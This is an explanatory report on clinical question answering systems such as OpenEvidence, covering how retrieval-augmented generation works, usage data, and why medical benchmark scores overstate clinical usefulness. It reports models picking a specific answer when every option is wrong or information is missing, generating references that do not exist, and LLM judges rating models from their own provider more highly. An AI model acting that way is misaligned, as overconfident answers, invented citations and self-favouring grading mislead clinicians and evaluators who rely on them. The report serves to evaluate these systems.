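# Can question answering systems give reliable guidance for clinical decisions, and what evidence would show it?

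## What do clinicians ask, and how do these systems produce an answer?

A clinical question answering system is software that takes a clinician's question in ordinary language and returns an answer, not only a list of documents. Doctors, nurses and pharmacists use these systems to choose treatments, look up doses, interpret test results and check guidelines. Early versions copied sentences from medical papers. Most current products use a large language model (LLM), which learns from large amounts of text and generates answers word by word, and many search the medical literature before answering. A prominent example is OpenEvidence, an American product that nearly a million clinicians have used. Wide use does not show that clinicians can safely act on the answers, which depends partly on what they ask and partly on how the software produces its answers.

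### Questions that go unanswered

Much of what researchers know about clinicians' questions comes from interviewing clinicians between patients. *Clinical questions raised by clinicians at the point of care* (Del Fiol, Workman and Gorman, 2014) pooled 11 such studies, with 7,012 questions. Clinicians raised 0.57 questions per patient on average (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.77). They pursued 51% of these questions and found answers to 78% of those they pursued, so about 60% of all questions went unanswered. These averages are a rough guide at best, because individual studies vary widely. *Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions* cites estimates from 0.07 to 1.85 questions per encounter, and three American studies in which between 45% and 70% of questions went unanswered.

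About a third of the questions in the pooled studies concerned drug treatment, and another quarter concerned the possible cause of a symptom, physical finding or test result. *Analysis of questions asked by family doctors regarding patient care* found a similar pattern, with family doctors most often asking about the cause of a symptom, the dose of a drug, or how to manage a disease or finding. Some of these questions have short answers, but others, such as whether a six-week-old baby exposed to chickenpox should receive an immunoglobulin injection, call for a judgement about one patient.

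Del Fiol and colleagues found that when clinicians do not look things up, it is mainly because they lack time or doubt that a useful answer exists. Clinicians who do search usually spend less than three minutes on a question (Kell, Marshall and colleagues, 2021, *What Would it Take to get Biomedical QA Systems into Practice?*). Many turn to Google, which does not rank results by the rigour of the research, or ask a colleague, whose advice may be incomplete or out of date.

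Most questions that primary care doctors ask seem to be answerable from online resources. In *Clinical questions in primary care*, Viegas Dias, Jasmins and colleagues (2022) collected questions from 31 doctors at two Lisbon practices, and two of the researchers then looked for answers online. They answered 191 of 206 valid questions (92.7%), nearly always from a clinical summary, which is a reference work such as UpToDate or DynaMed whose editors digest the research in advance. Of the 206 questions, 132 asked for general knowledge about a condition, test or treatment, which reference works handle well. But the researchers also answered 71 of the 74 questions that bore on a specific decision.

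Time is the harder obstacle. The median search in Lisbon took four minutes, and researchers ran those searches with no patient waiting. Working from research papers takes far longer. *Text summarization as a decision support aid* cites an average of 30 minutes per question for clinicians using MEDLINE, the main index of medical journals. A system that returns a referenced summary in seconds therefore meets a real need if the summary is sound.

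### The evidence an answer should draw on

Kell and colleagues judge these systems by the standards of evidence-based medicine, in which rigorous research counts for more than habit or one expert's opinion. In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients to treatments by chance, so a difference in outcome is likely to be due to the treatment rather than to differences between the patients. In a systematic review, researchers use a stated method to find, appraise and combine all the research on one question. A clinical guideline is a set of recommendations from a professional or public body, ideally based on systematic reviews. In England that body is often the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE).

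GRADE is a widely used scheme for rating confidence in a body of evidence, from high to very low. Raters consider the type of study, the precision of the results and any design flaws that could have biased them. GRADE also distinguishes strong recommendations, which suit nearly all patients in the situation described, from conditional (or weak) ones, where the right choice depends more on the patient's circumstances and preferences.

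Strong recommendations are fairly rare in answers to everyday questions. Of the 74 decision questions in Lisbon, 11 had answers based on a strong recommendation and 18 had answers based on a conditional one. The resource gave no rating for 21, and the answers to the other 24 contained several recommendations, so no single rating applied. A system that replied to all 74 with a plain instruction would often sound more certain than its sources.

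### Three ways to produce an answer

The older systems extract passages from publications. AskHERMES, from 2011, answered a clinician's question with a list of excerpts, sorted by topic, with links, authors and dates. CLINIQA, from 2018, returned whole abstracts of papers. These systems copy their wording from the source, so they cannot misquote it, but they can pick the wrong passage or leave out a qualification in the next sentence. The clinician also has to combine the passages into advice.

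An LLM can answer a clinical question without searching for documents. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to improve its prediction of the next word in a text, and those numbers come to encode a good deal of medicine. When a clinician asks about a urinary infection, the model uses them to generate a likely continuation of the text. The answer comes quickly and reads well, and with a strong model it is often right. But its sentences aren't linked to source documents, so a clinician who wants to check a dose has to find a source separately. The answer may also be out of date if a guideline has changed since the training data was collected. If the clinician asks for references, the model may generate plausible ones that do not exist.

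In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system first fetches passages from a document collection, and a language model then writes an answer from them. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of early evaluations, describes OpenEvidence as a RAG product that draws on curated sources and cites them explicitly. Whether a system counts as RAG or a plain LLM depends more on how it is used than on which product it is, since a general chatbot with web search switched on is also doing a form of retrieval.

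### How retrieval-augmented generation works

Before anyone asks a question, the developer gathers documents and splits each one into passages, often a paragraph or a few hundred words long. Whole papers are too long and cover too many topics to match well against a short question. Where the splits fall can matter. For example, a guideline may give the dose of an antibiotic in one paragraph and, in the next, rule the drug out for patients with poor kidney function. If those paragraphs end up in separate passages, a search may return the dose without the exception.

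A second model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers that represents its meaning. Training adjusts the model so that texts about similar things have vectors that are close together, even when they share few words. For example, the vectors for "bladder infection" and "lower urinary tract infection" should be close. The system stores the vectors in an index.

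When a question arrives, the same model turns it into a vector too, and the system looks for the passages whose vectors lie closest. A common measure is cosine similarity. For a question vector *q* and a passage vector *p*, it is

similarity(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*p*‖),

the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The value is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. The system keeps the highest-scoring passages, perhaps ten or twenty. Many developers add an ordinary keyword search, which copes better with drug names and abbreviations, and a further model that reads each candidate passage next to the question and reorders the list.

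That formula doesn't measure the quality of the evidence. A passage from an editorial about trimethoprim can be as close to the question as the national guideline is, or closer if its wording matches. Preference for better evidence has to come from the choice of documents, a rule that ranks guidelines above case reports, or a label that the clinician can see. OpenEvidence added such a label in July 2026. Pennic (2026), in *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*, reports that the feature applies the GRADE framework to the literature and displays the result. How well retrieval picks out trustworthy sources in practice has to be tested.

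In the last step, the system gives the language model the question, the fetched passages and an instruction to answer from them and cite them. The model then generates the answer word by word. The passages strongly affect which words it produces, but its training still affects them too, so the answer can add a claim that none of the passages contains or soften one that they do. A reference number at the end of a sentence shows that the system linked the sentence to a source, but the clinician still has to check whether the source supports it.

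*OpenEvidence*, a product review from the University of Toronto (Martyniuk and McNeil, 2026), describes a search bar where clinicians can enter a long question with details of the patient's case. The system returns a summary and a linked list of references. By April 2026 the company, also called OpenEvidence, had signed licensing deals with the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the JAMA Network, the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, Wiley and Cochrane. Advertising funds the service, which is free for verified health professionals.

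Basic RAG searches once, using the clinician's own words. Newer systems can search in several rounds. The language model breaks the question into parts, writes a query for each, reads the results and writes further queries if something is missing. For a urinary infection in a patient with kidney disease, the first round might return the general guideline. A phrase in it about kidney function would prompt a second search on dosing, and a third might look for local antibiotic resistance rates. The model stops when it has enough information or reaches a limit on time or cost. Developers call this kind of search agentic because the model chooses each next step. It can find evidence that a single query would miss, but a mistake in an early round can misdirect later ones.

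OpenEvidence released its agentic mode, DeepConsult, in mid-2025. It produces a long report instead of a short answer. datadrivenmed's *OpenEvidence Assessment* describes it as cross-referencing hundreds of studies in parallel, using about 100 times as much computation as a standard query. Martyniuk and McNeil asked DeepConsult the same question about cervical screening twice, a month apart, from the same account. The first report had 13 references and the second 23. New publications may explain part of the change, but a system that composes its own queries can also search differently each time. An UpToDate article, by contrast, stays the same until its editors revise it.

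### Who asks, and about what

The best evidence on use comes from a study that Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues published in *JAMA* on October 15, 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), the study covered 952,008 verified US clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, who sent OpenEvidence about 271 million queries between January 2024 and June 2026. Monthly active users grew from 355 to 703,265 over that period. *950,000 Clinicians Rely on AI for Treatment Decisions* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the average number of queries per user rose from 18.0 to 39.5 a month. Multiplying the final user count by the final average gives nearly 28 million queries in June 2026.

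The daily use that OpenEvidence has reported seems unlikely given its later monthly use. Months before June 2026, the company said that more than 40% of US physicians, around 400,000 people, consulted it every day. Physicians made up 58.4% of the users in the *JAMA* study. If they made up the same share of monthly users in June 2026, about 410,000 physicians used the platform at least once that month.

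Use is heaviest among physicians early in their careers. Physicians within ten years of graduation had a share of use 2.54 times their share of the workforce, and the ratio for residents and fellows was 1.84. Among specialties, the ratio was highest for oncologists and haematologists, at 2.00, and below 0.25 for radiologists, orthopaedic surgeons and ophthalmologists. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants sent 44.5 queries per active month, compared with 37.1 for physicians.

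The researchers used a language model to sort queries by purpose. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that 51.9% of queries were about clinical decisions and 13.9% about diagnosis. Gesund.at's *KI im Praxisalltag* (2026), an Austrian account of the same study, reports that 38.8 million queries were classified, 33.1% of them about treatment and management and 14.1% about drug information. Treatment, drug information and diagnosis add up to 61.1%, so at least one of them, most likely drug information, must fall partly or wholly outside the 51.9%. If drug information does, the 51.9% figure understates how often an answer bears on patient care, since a clinician who looks up a dose is usually about to prescribe.

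Many of the questions fell outside the asker's own specialty, from 35% for oncologists to 88% for emergency physicians. The emergency figure is probably high partly because of the method, since nearly everything that comes through an emergency department also belongs to some other specialty. Before these tools existed, 51% of clinicians surveyed in *Unanswered clinical questions* already reported meeting important questions beyond their expertise. The pattern matters for safety because clinicians have much less knowledge to check an answer against when it falls outside their specialty. A cardiologist, for example, may well notice a wrong answer about heart failure but miss one about a skin disease.

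The study measured use, so it cannot show whether the answers were right, whether clinicians followed them or whether any patient did better. Jena, the corresponding author, told Harvard Medical School that information on how AI affects patients is still limited. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and Iamedicale.org's *OpenEvidence* (2026) points out that the JAMA Network, which published the study, licenses content to the platform. Those ties are a modest worry for counts of users and queries, but would be a larger one for a study of accuracy. The accompanying *JAMA* editorial warned that a citation does not guarantee that the system has interpreted the source properly or that the source applies to the patient.

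The figures also describe one product in one country. OpenEvidence withdrew from the European Union in spring 2026. A platform can be heavily used even if clinicians don't consult it for most patients. In a survey of American hospital physicians by Bagla and colleagues (2026), two-thirds had taken up AI tools without oversight from their institution, but most used them in fewer than a quarter of encounters.

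### Why a correct answer may not be enough

Kell and colleagues ask what a clinician would need from an answer before acting on it. In their example, a clinician asks which antibiotic to use for a urinary tract infection, and the system returns "trimethoprim 200mg". The answer is reasonable, since trimethoprim is a standard treatment, and it would get full marks on a test with that phrase in its answer key.

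Still, nobody could write a safe prescription from this phrase, because it omits how often to take the drug and for how many days. The right dose may differ for a child or for someone with impaired kidneys. Local bacteria may be resistant to trimethoprim, and some patients may not need an antibiotic at all. Kell and colleagues compare the phrase with the 2019 NICE guideline, which recommends a different drug, nitrofurantoin, if the patient's estimated glomerular filtration rate (a measure of how well the kidneys filter the blood) is at least 45 ml per minute. The dose is 100 mg in modified-release form twice a day for three days, or 50 mg four times a day if that form is unavailable.

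From cases like this they derive six criteria for a useful answer:

1. Reliable sources. The answer is only as good as the document it came from. A sound national guideline on urinary infections deserves trust, while an editorial or a single case report may be safe to ignore. A system that treats all publications alike cannot make that distinction.

2. Guidance. Clinicians often ask "Should I...?", and they want a recommended action with its conditions attached. Kell and colleagues suggest that the system attribute the advice, along the lines of "this guideline suggests the following", which invites the clinician to think about whether it applies. A bare drug name reads as an absolute.

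3. Fit to the setting. Resistance patterns, drug costs and supplies differ between places and change over time. In another of their examples, a clinician in Nottingham asks about bone scans for men on long-term hormone treatment for prostate cancer, and the system finds a guideline from a hospital in the Wirral, in a different region. The scans may not be as easy to get in Nottingham.

4. Sufficient rationale. The clinician needs to see the sources, extracts and reasoning behind an answer in order to judge it. Kell and colleagues cite earlier research in which users preferred a paragraph of text to a short phrase, because the surrounding words let them check that the answer matched its source.

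5. Resolution of conflicting evidence. The system should put the more rigorous source first. When sources of similar quality disagree, it should show the disagreement. Asked whether spinal manipulation helps headaches, a system might find one publication in favour and two reviews that judge the evidence inconclusive. A plain yes or no would hide that.

6. Communication of uncertainty. The system should make clear when evidence is weak, absent or of doubtful relevance, and sometimes it should decline to recommend anything. For the question of whether speech therapy helps slurred speech after a brain injury, a search might turn up no relevant studies at all, and the clinician should learn that.

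The criteria overlap. Resistance to trimethoprim, for instance, falls under setting, but it also falls under uncertainty if the system has no local resistance data. Patient details such as age, kidney function and other illnesses have no separate criterion, although the urinary infection example depends on them. They are covered partly by guidance, which has to state its conditions, and partly by fit to the setting.

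Kell and colleagues reached their list of criteria by argument and say it still needs testing with clinicians at work. They also wrote before LLMs became dominant in the field, and thought summaries should probably consist of extracts, to stay faithful to the source. Today's products generate nearly all their text, so clinicians read a paraphrase, which makes the fourth criterion more important than it was in 2021.

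The list omits speed, even though lack of time is one of the main reasons clinicians leave questions unanswered. An answer about urinary infections that gave the dose, its conditions, the source, the local resistance rate and the remaining doubts would be safer to act on than "trimethoprim 200mg". But it would take longer to read, and clinicians usually spend less than three minutes on the whole search.

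## Why does a high test score say so little about usefulness in the clinic?

In September 2026 OpenEvidence reported that Darwin, its most advanced model, had correctly answered all 660 questions on MedQA, a multiple-choice test in the style of the American medical licensing exam. MedQA is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with agreed answers or scoring rules that researchers use to compare systems. OpenEvidence also compared Darwin with three general-purpose models. According to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1%.

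OpenEvidence qualified the result by noting that benchmarks like this test a model working alone, while doctors use these tools to support their own judgement. A more basic problem is that most benchmarks don't check for what a clinician needs from an answer.

### What the main benchmarks ask

BioASQ is a long-running competition in which systems answer questions from biomedical papers. An expert panel writes the questions, and the answer may be a yes or no, a name, a list of names or a short summary. In one question, systems must name the most common disease caused by faulty or missing primary cilia, tiny hair-like structures on cells. The expected answer is autosomal recessive polycystic kidney disease.

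PubMedQA tests whether a system can read a single paper. Its questions, such as whether giving statins before coronary bypass surgery reduces atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), come from the titles of research papers. The system gets the paper's abstract without its conclusion and answers yes, no or maybe.

MedQA questions describe a patient and offer several answers. In one question, a woman who is 22 weeks pregnant has had burning on urination for a day, with no fever and no tenderness over the kidneys. The correct answer is nitrofurantoin, and the other options are ampicillin, ceftriaxone and doxycycline. A model gets the mark by giving the correct letter. It doesn't have to state the dose, the length of treatment or the guideline behind the choice.

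HealthBench, from OpenAI, uses open conversations and rubric grading, which means scoring an answer against a list of criteria written beforehand. In one conversation, a user has found a 70-year-old neighbour on the floor, unresponsive but apparently breathing, and asks what to do. Doctors wrote the criteria, such as telling the user to call the emergency services, and gave each one a number of points. An LLM judge, a language model that stands in for a human expert, then decides which criteria the answer meets. If criterion *i* carries *p*ᵢ points, and *m*ᵢ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 when it does not, the score is

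score = Σ *m*ᵢ*p*ᵢ / Σ *p*ᵢ,

where the lower sum includes only criteria with positive points. Criteria that describe harmful content have negative points, so meeting one lowers the score.

The table shows which of the six utility criteria each benchmark could detect.

| Criterion | BioASQ | PubMedQA | MedQA | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable sources | No | No | No | If the rubric covers it |
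| Guidance | No | No | Partly, as a choice of action | Yes |
| Fit to the setting | No | No | No | If the rubric covers it |
| Sufficient rationale | Yes, as extracts | Yes, as the paper's conclusion | No | Partly |
| Conflicting evidence | No | No | No | If the rubric covers it |
| Uncertainty | No | Barely, through "maybe" | No | If the rubric covers it |

The BioASQ and PubMedQA columns largely follow Kell and colleagues, who judged in 2021 that both datasets meet only the rationale criterion. Neither dataset can test how a system handles conflicting evidence, because BioASQ's organisers removed conflicting papers and PubMedQA provides only one abstract per question.

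HealthBench has the broadest coverage, but it checks only what each rubric's writer thought to include. The judge also grades each answer without opening the cited sources, so the score doesn't show whether those sources support the answer. OpenEvidence has complained that the scoring rewards arbitrary style choices. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* quotes the company's example of an answer that scored 20% worse because it lacked a specific email header. One example, chosen by a company with a stake in the result, doesn't show how common such criteria are.

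### What researchers had tested by 2023

The systematic review *Question answering systems for health professionals at the point of care* (Kell, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of how researchers evaluated the older systems. Kell and colleagues searched four databases, screened more than 7,000 records and included 79 studies that each described a complete system for health professionals and tested it in some way.

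No tool existed for judging bias in studies of question answering systems, so the reviewers adapted PROBAST, a checklist for studies of clinical prediction models. A prediction model takes facts about a patient and estimates, for example, the chance that the patient has a disease. A question answering system similarly takes a question and predicts the best answer. The reviewers therefore treated questions as the patients, the features that the software extracts from the text as the predictors, and answers as the outcomes. For each part, they judged whether flaws in the design could have distorted the results and whether the material resembled general clinical practice.

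They rated 85% of the systems at high risk of bias overall, mainly because of the questions. Many were too simple, and most were hypothetical and not written by health professionals. Only 5 studies used questions that clinicians had asked during consultations. In 13 studies topic experts wrote the questions, in 9 the researchers wrote their own, and in 3 the questions came from people with no direct experience of healthcare. The features caused few problems. They mostly rated the risk of bias from the answers as "unclear", because the studies did not properly describe where the answers came from or how the researchers had scored them.

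Kell and colleagues also rated each system against their six criteria as meeting it completely, partially or not at all:

- Reliable sources: 5 systems met this completely.
- Guidance: most systems met this at least partially.
- Fit to the setting: very few gave answers specific to a place or specialty.
- Sufficient rationale: 2 met this completely.
- Resolution of conflicting evidence: 1 met this completely.
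- Communication of uncertainty: 1 met this completely, although the reviewers also write that no system presented any information about the certainty of its answers.

Eight studies completely met at least one criterion. The four criteria with exact counts account for only seven of these studies, because one fact-checking system met the last three criteria on the list. The eighth study must therefore have met the criterion for guidance or the one for setting.

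By the preprint's count, 47 of the 79 studies measured accuracy. Only 7 asked users to assess the design, usability or relevance of the answers. Ten studies used ROUGE, which scores an answer by how many words it shares with a reference text. ROUGE doesn't account for negation. "Give nitrofurantoin" and "Do not give nitrofurantoin" overlap heavily, so the wrong one can still score well, but a clinician who acted on it could harm the patient.

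The reviewers ran their search on February 7, 2023, about ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Nine of the included systems used pretrained language models, but only for tasks such as selecting or reordering passages. The low counts for rationale and sources therefore aren't evidence against current products, many of which routinely cite the literature. The criticism of the tests still applies, because developers still advertise scores on exam questions. Kell and colleagues advise clinicians to be cautious about any system advertised on accuracy alone.

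### When nearly every answer is right

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. On MedQA, Darwin missed none of the 660 questions, Claude Fable 5 missed 2, Gemini 3.7 Flash missed 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol missed 6. If two models were equally good, any question that only one of them got right would be as likely to favour either. Darwin's two-question lead over Claude Fable 5 would then be as likely as two coin tosses landing the same way, which happens half the time. Six tosses all land the same way about 3% of the time, so Darwin's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol may be real, but it is still less than one question in a hundred.

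Harder tests spread the scores out again. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI* gives Darwin's scores on three of them as 72.8% on MedXpertQA, 82.7% on HealthBench Professional and 87.2% on NOHARM. But difficulty alone doesn't establish construct validity, which is whether a test measures what people take it to measure. Examiners can assume that a medical student who passes a licensing exam has other abilities too, because the student has also spent years seeing patients under supervision. A language model has had no such training, so the same score supports a much narrower conclusion.

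A system that scores well on a test may not be useful in the clinic, for at least five separate reasons. Researchers have tested some of these reasons far better than others.

### Questions the model has already seen

MedQA and similar benchmarks are public, so their questions and answers may end up in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. The model can then reproduce an answer from that data without being able to solve a new problem of the same kind.

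People in the field often object that models saw the test questions and answers in training, but they rarely measure this. Bagla reports that peer reviewers raised the objection against a study comparing clinical products with general models on MedQA and HealthBench. OpenEvidence has publicly made the same complaint about other companies' models. It would also apply to Darwin's perfect score, unless the company kept MedQA out of Darwin's training.

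One indirect check is to compare models' results on old and recent exam questions. Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026), in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, gave several models 172 rheumatology questions from Spain's entrance exam for specialist training, 142 from exams up to 2022–23 and 30 from the three exams since. GPT-6 Sol answered 171 correctly, including all 30 recent ones, and missed one from 2011–12. On the recent questions, three other models scored within 4 percentage points of their results on the older ones, and a fourth scored 3 to 9 points lower.

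If memorization explained most of the high scores, they should have dropped clearly on the newer questions. But thirty questions is a small sample, and even the latest exam may have been online before some of the models finished training. A more reliable way to limit the effect of memorization is to keep replacing the questions. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with MedEvalArena, a benchmark that researchers can regenerate.

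### Answer options that give clues

On a multiple-choice test, a model can choose an answer by ruling out the implausible options or by picking the one that most often goes with words in the question. It can't rely on these strategies in the clinic, where no one supplies a short list of treatments that is known to include the correct one.

*The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) isolates this effect using questions that depend on a medical image. When the researchers removed the images, GPT-5 still answered 37.7% correctly. They then replaced the wrong options, one at a time, with irrelevant ones from other questions. Once all four were irrelevant, GPT-5 scored 20.0%, the same as guessing among five options. The original set of options had therefore raised its score by nearly 18 percentage points, even though it could not see the images.

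The researchers also replaced one wrong option with "Unknown", which a cautious model should have chosen because the image was missing. Instead, every model's score rose, typically by 5 to 8 points, apparently because the change left one fewer plausible option to rule out.

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked each altered question and confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them. All six models did worse on those 68 than on the originals. Accuracy fell least for DeepSeek-R1, by 9 percentage points, and most for Llama-3.3-70B, from 81% to 43%.

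Bedi and colleagues read the drop as a sign that models match familiar patterns instead of reasoning. That is plausible, but there are other explanations. Choosing "None of the other answers" requires rejecting every alternative, which is harder than recognising one good answer. Exam-style prompts also encourage models to pick something specific. The study had no comparison group of doctors, whose scores might have dropped too.

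In July 2026, Afrasyab reported a similar test on newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*. He removed the correct option from 100 MedQA questions and told the models in the prompt that the right answer might not be on the list. GPT-5.5 still chose a wrong option on 12% of the questions. When he removed the description of the patient and added an option to answer that there was too little information, GPT-5.5 picked a specific answer 17% of the time.

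The 12% may make the models look slightly worse than they are. Afrasyab applied the change to all 100 of his questions, while Bedi's clinician had confirmed it for only 68 of hers, so some of the choices marked wrong may have been defensible. Afrasyab also reshuffled the options and found little effect on three of the four models, so the position of the right answer no longer seems to be much of a clue.

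Newer models can still pick an answer when every specific option is wrong. In October 2026 Madrid-García and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol 70 diagnostic cases, each with a list of candidate diagnoses followed by "None of the above". The true diagnosis was missing from the list in 18 cases, but GPT-6 Sol never chose "None of the above". The prompt asked for the most likely diagnosis and, unlike Afrasyab's, did not encourage the model to reject the whole list. The contrast suggests that wording matters a great deal. A clinician who types "Which of these three drugs should I use?" is also giving the system a closed list, and may not think to add that all three could be wrong.

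### Cases with nothing missing

Exam writers include the facts a candidate needs and leave out most of the rest. In a consultation, someone first has to work out what to ask, what to examine and which tests to order.

Technology Networks describes a study that tested 21 language models on clinical scenarios step by step. Given all the relevant information, every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but all of them did poorly at earlier steps, such as listing possible diagnoses to test. A benchmark that scores only the final diagnosis would have missed this weakness.

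Afrasyab tested how the four models respond when part of the user's message is missing. He deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations and collected the models' replies. A good reply would mention the gap, ask a question or qualify its advice. Two independent clinicians judged a sample of 50 replies without knowing which model had written them. One judged that 70% of the replies handled the missing information appropriately, the other only 52%, and they considered the rest too confident.

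Afrasyab himself audited the 33 crudely cut prompts behind the sample and found that 24 broke off in the middle of a word and 14 could still be answered as they stood. But the results were no better when he looked only at the 28 replies to clinical questions that lacked important information. One clinician approved of 68% of these replies and the other approved of 46%.

LLM judges passed between 66% and 84% of the same 50 replies, more than the stricter clinician did. They also tended to rate models from their own provider more highly, enough to change which model appeared the least overconfident. HealthBench relies on an LLM judge for all its scores, so this could affect the whole benchmark. However, the lenient marking was found on one criterion, and judges may do better on simpler ones, such as whether an answer mentions calling an ambulance.

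### One correct answer by design

A benchmark needs an answer key to mark answers automatically. An answer key works for a question about the cause of a kidney disease, but it works less well for questions where the evidence is limited or experts disagree, and clinicians often search the literature for answers to those questions.

In *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, researchers asked GPT-5 whether surgery to fix the shoulder blade improves arm function in people with muscular dystrophy. GPT-5 wrote that there were no randomised trials and that all the data were observational, but still answered "yes" where the correct label was "no evidence". The error showed up only because the test's designers had included that label. With only "yes" and "no" available, they would have marked a guess about an open question as if the answer were known.

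The answer key can also be wrong. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) examines a benchmark of clinical calculations whose makers produced some of the answers with a language model. When the researchers recalculated all 1,047 answers, they found at least 286 (27.3%) that fell outside the benchmark's own tolerance or could not be computed. On a sample of 50, doctors' answers matched the recalculated values 37 times and the original key 10 times. In a controlled experiment, correcting the answers used for training changed a model's measured accuracy by about 9 percentage points.

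Exam boards check their questions more carefully than that, so MedQA's answer key probably has far fewer errors. But even a few flawed questions matter when scores are close to 100%. GPT-6 Sol's single miss on the Spanish exam was on preventing hip fractures, and four other models also differed from the official answer in both languages. All five models may have been wrong, or the advice may have changed since 2011. A model that scores 100% has matched the key on every question, including any whose official answer is out of date.

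Marking can go wrong even when the answer key is right. *Medmarks* (2026), which describes a large set of automated medical tests, reports that early versions of the marking software failed some correct answers because of how the answers were formatted. Most of the formatting problems came from smaller models and those fine-tuned on medical text, but GPT-5.1 also sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt asked for a concise answer.

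### Questions unlike those in practice

Clinicians mostly ask these systems about treatments, drugs and the meaning of particular findings, often outside their own specialty, while licensing exams test what every new doctor should know. Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Reasoning or Knowledge* that some questions in MedQA and PubMedQA need several steps of reasoning, while others need only a remembered fact. A single overall score can therefore hide weak reasoning when recall is good.

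The rheumatology study by Madrid-García and colleagues is the clearest recent evidence of how much the type of question matters, because it tested the same models on exam questions and on written descriptions of real patients. The patient cases came with 5 to 18 candidate diagnoses, while the exam questions had four or five options. In the 52 cases whose list included the true diagnosis, GPT-6 Sol chose it 76.9% of the time, compared with 99.4% on the exam. The longer lists explain some of the gap but probably not most of it.

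The models' confidence was also less reliable on the patient cases than on the exam. Jev is a new kind of model that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. On the exam, Jev gave a probability of at least 0.90 to about three quarters of its answers, and 98.5% of those were correct. On the patient cases, only 13 answers reached that level, and 11 were correct. A hospital that had used the exam to decide when to trust Jev would have expected about one confident answer in 65 to be wrong, not two in 13. Thirteen answers are too few to estimate the true rate precisely, but they are a good reason to check a confidence threshold on the kind of question it will be used for.

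These cases aren't typical of daily practice either. Sixty of the 70 came from published case reports, which covered rare rheumatic diseases and conditions that doctors might mistake for them. A system that fails on some of them might still answer a family doctor's questions about gout well. So the lower score is no better than the exam mark for estimating how often a clinician would get a wrong answer. To estimate that, researchers need a sample of the questions clinicians ask in practice, which only 5 of the 79 studies in the 2024 review had.

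### What benchmarks are good for

Benchmarks remain popular partly because they are cheap and quick. Madrid-García and colleagues ran nine model set-ups through both of their tests, three times each, in six days. Afrasyab needed doctors to read only 50 replies, but he could not recruit a third outside clinician and served as the third rater himself. Sophont's *Medmarks v0.1, a new LLM benchmark suite of medical tasks* covers 46 models on 20 benchmarks, more than any panel of doctors could easily assess. Models also change every few weeks, and developers can rerun the same questions after an update to check quickly whether something has broken.

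Fixed questions also make controlled experiments possible. Bedi and Afrasyab could measure the effect of removing an answer because they had the original questions and an answer key. Much of the evidence against taking benchmark scores at face value comes from researchers who altered a benchmark and ran it again.

A low score is much easier to interpret than a high one. On the Spanish exam for doctors entering specialist training, a small model called Laya got 22% of the questions right in Spanish and 25% in English, close to the 23% expected from guessing. Qwen3-8B, a general model small enough to run on a local computer, got 64% and 68%. A model that misses a third of these questions lacks knowledge clinicians would expect it to have, so a hospital can rule it out before spending staff time on a trial.

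## Does searching the literature supply relevant and trustworthy sources?

Exam questions mostly test what a model learned in training, but a product that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) also depends on the passages it fetches. A passage may be irrelevant, such as one from a guideline on kidney stones when the clinician asked about a bladder infection. Or it may be relevant but a poor basis for treatment, such as one from an editorial, a withdrawn paper or a guideline that a newer one has replaced.

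### Most fetched passages do not help

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) measured relevance in the most detail, in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*. They took 100 questions that patients had sent to doctors on an online platform and 100 in the style of the American medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered every question with and without retrieval, which gave 800 answers. Eighteen medical experts then made 80,502 judgements about the passages, references and answers.

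The researchers took an expert's answer to each question and listed the statements that a correct answer had to contain, about ten per question. They counted a passage as relevant if it supported at least one of these statements, even partly. This is stricter than requiring a passage to be on the right topic. For example, a passage on how common bladder infections are would not count if the question was how to treat one.

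For each question, the system fetched 16 passages from a collection that included PubMed, Wikipedia, clinical guidelines and medical textbooks. Only 22% of the passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions, none were. Together, the passages supported 33% of the essential statements. For exam-style questions, 15% of passages were relevant, compared with 28% for patients' questions. Kim and colleagues attribute this difference to the detailed medical history and symptoms in the exam cases. Clinicians who paste a patient's details into the search bar may have the same problem.

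On average, three or four of the 16 passages for each question were relevant. GPT-4o's answers listed about five references each, including roughly two relevant passages and two or three irrelevant ones. About half of the answers also included a reference that matched none of the passages. GPT-4o therefore left out about half of the relevant passages, and most of the passages it did cite were irrelevant. Llama cited only 28% of the relevant passages. Nearly a third of the questions had no relevant passages, so the rest averaged about five each.

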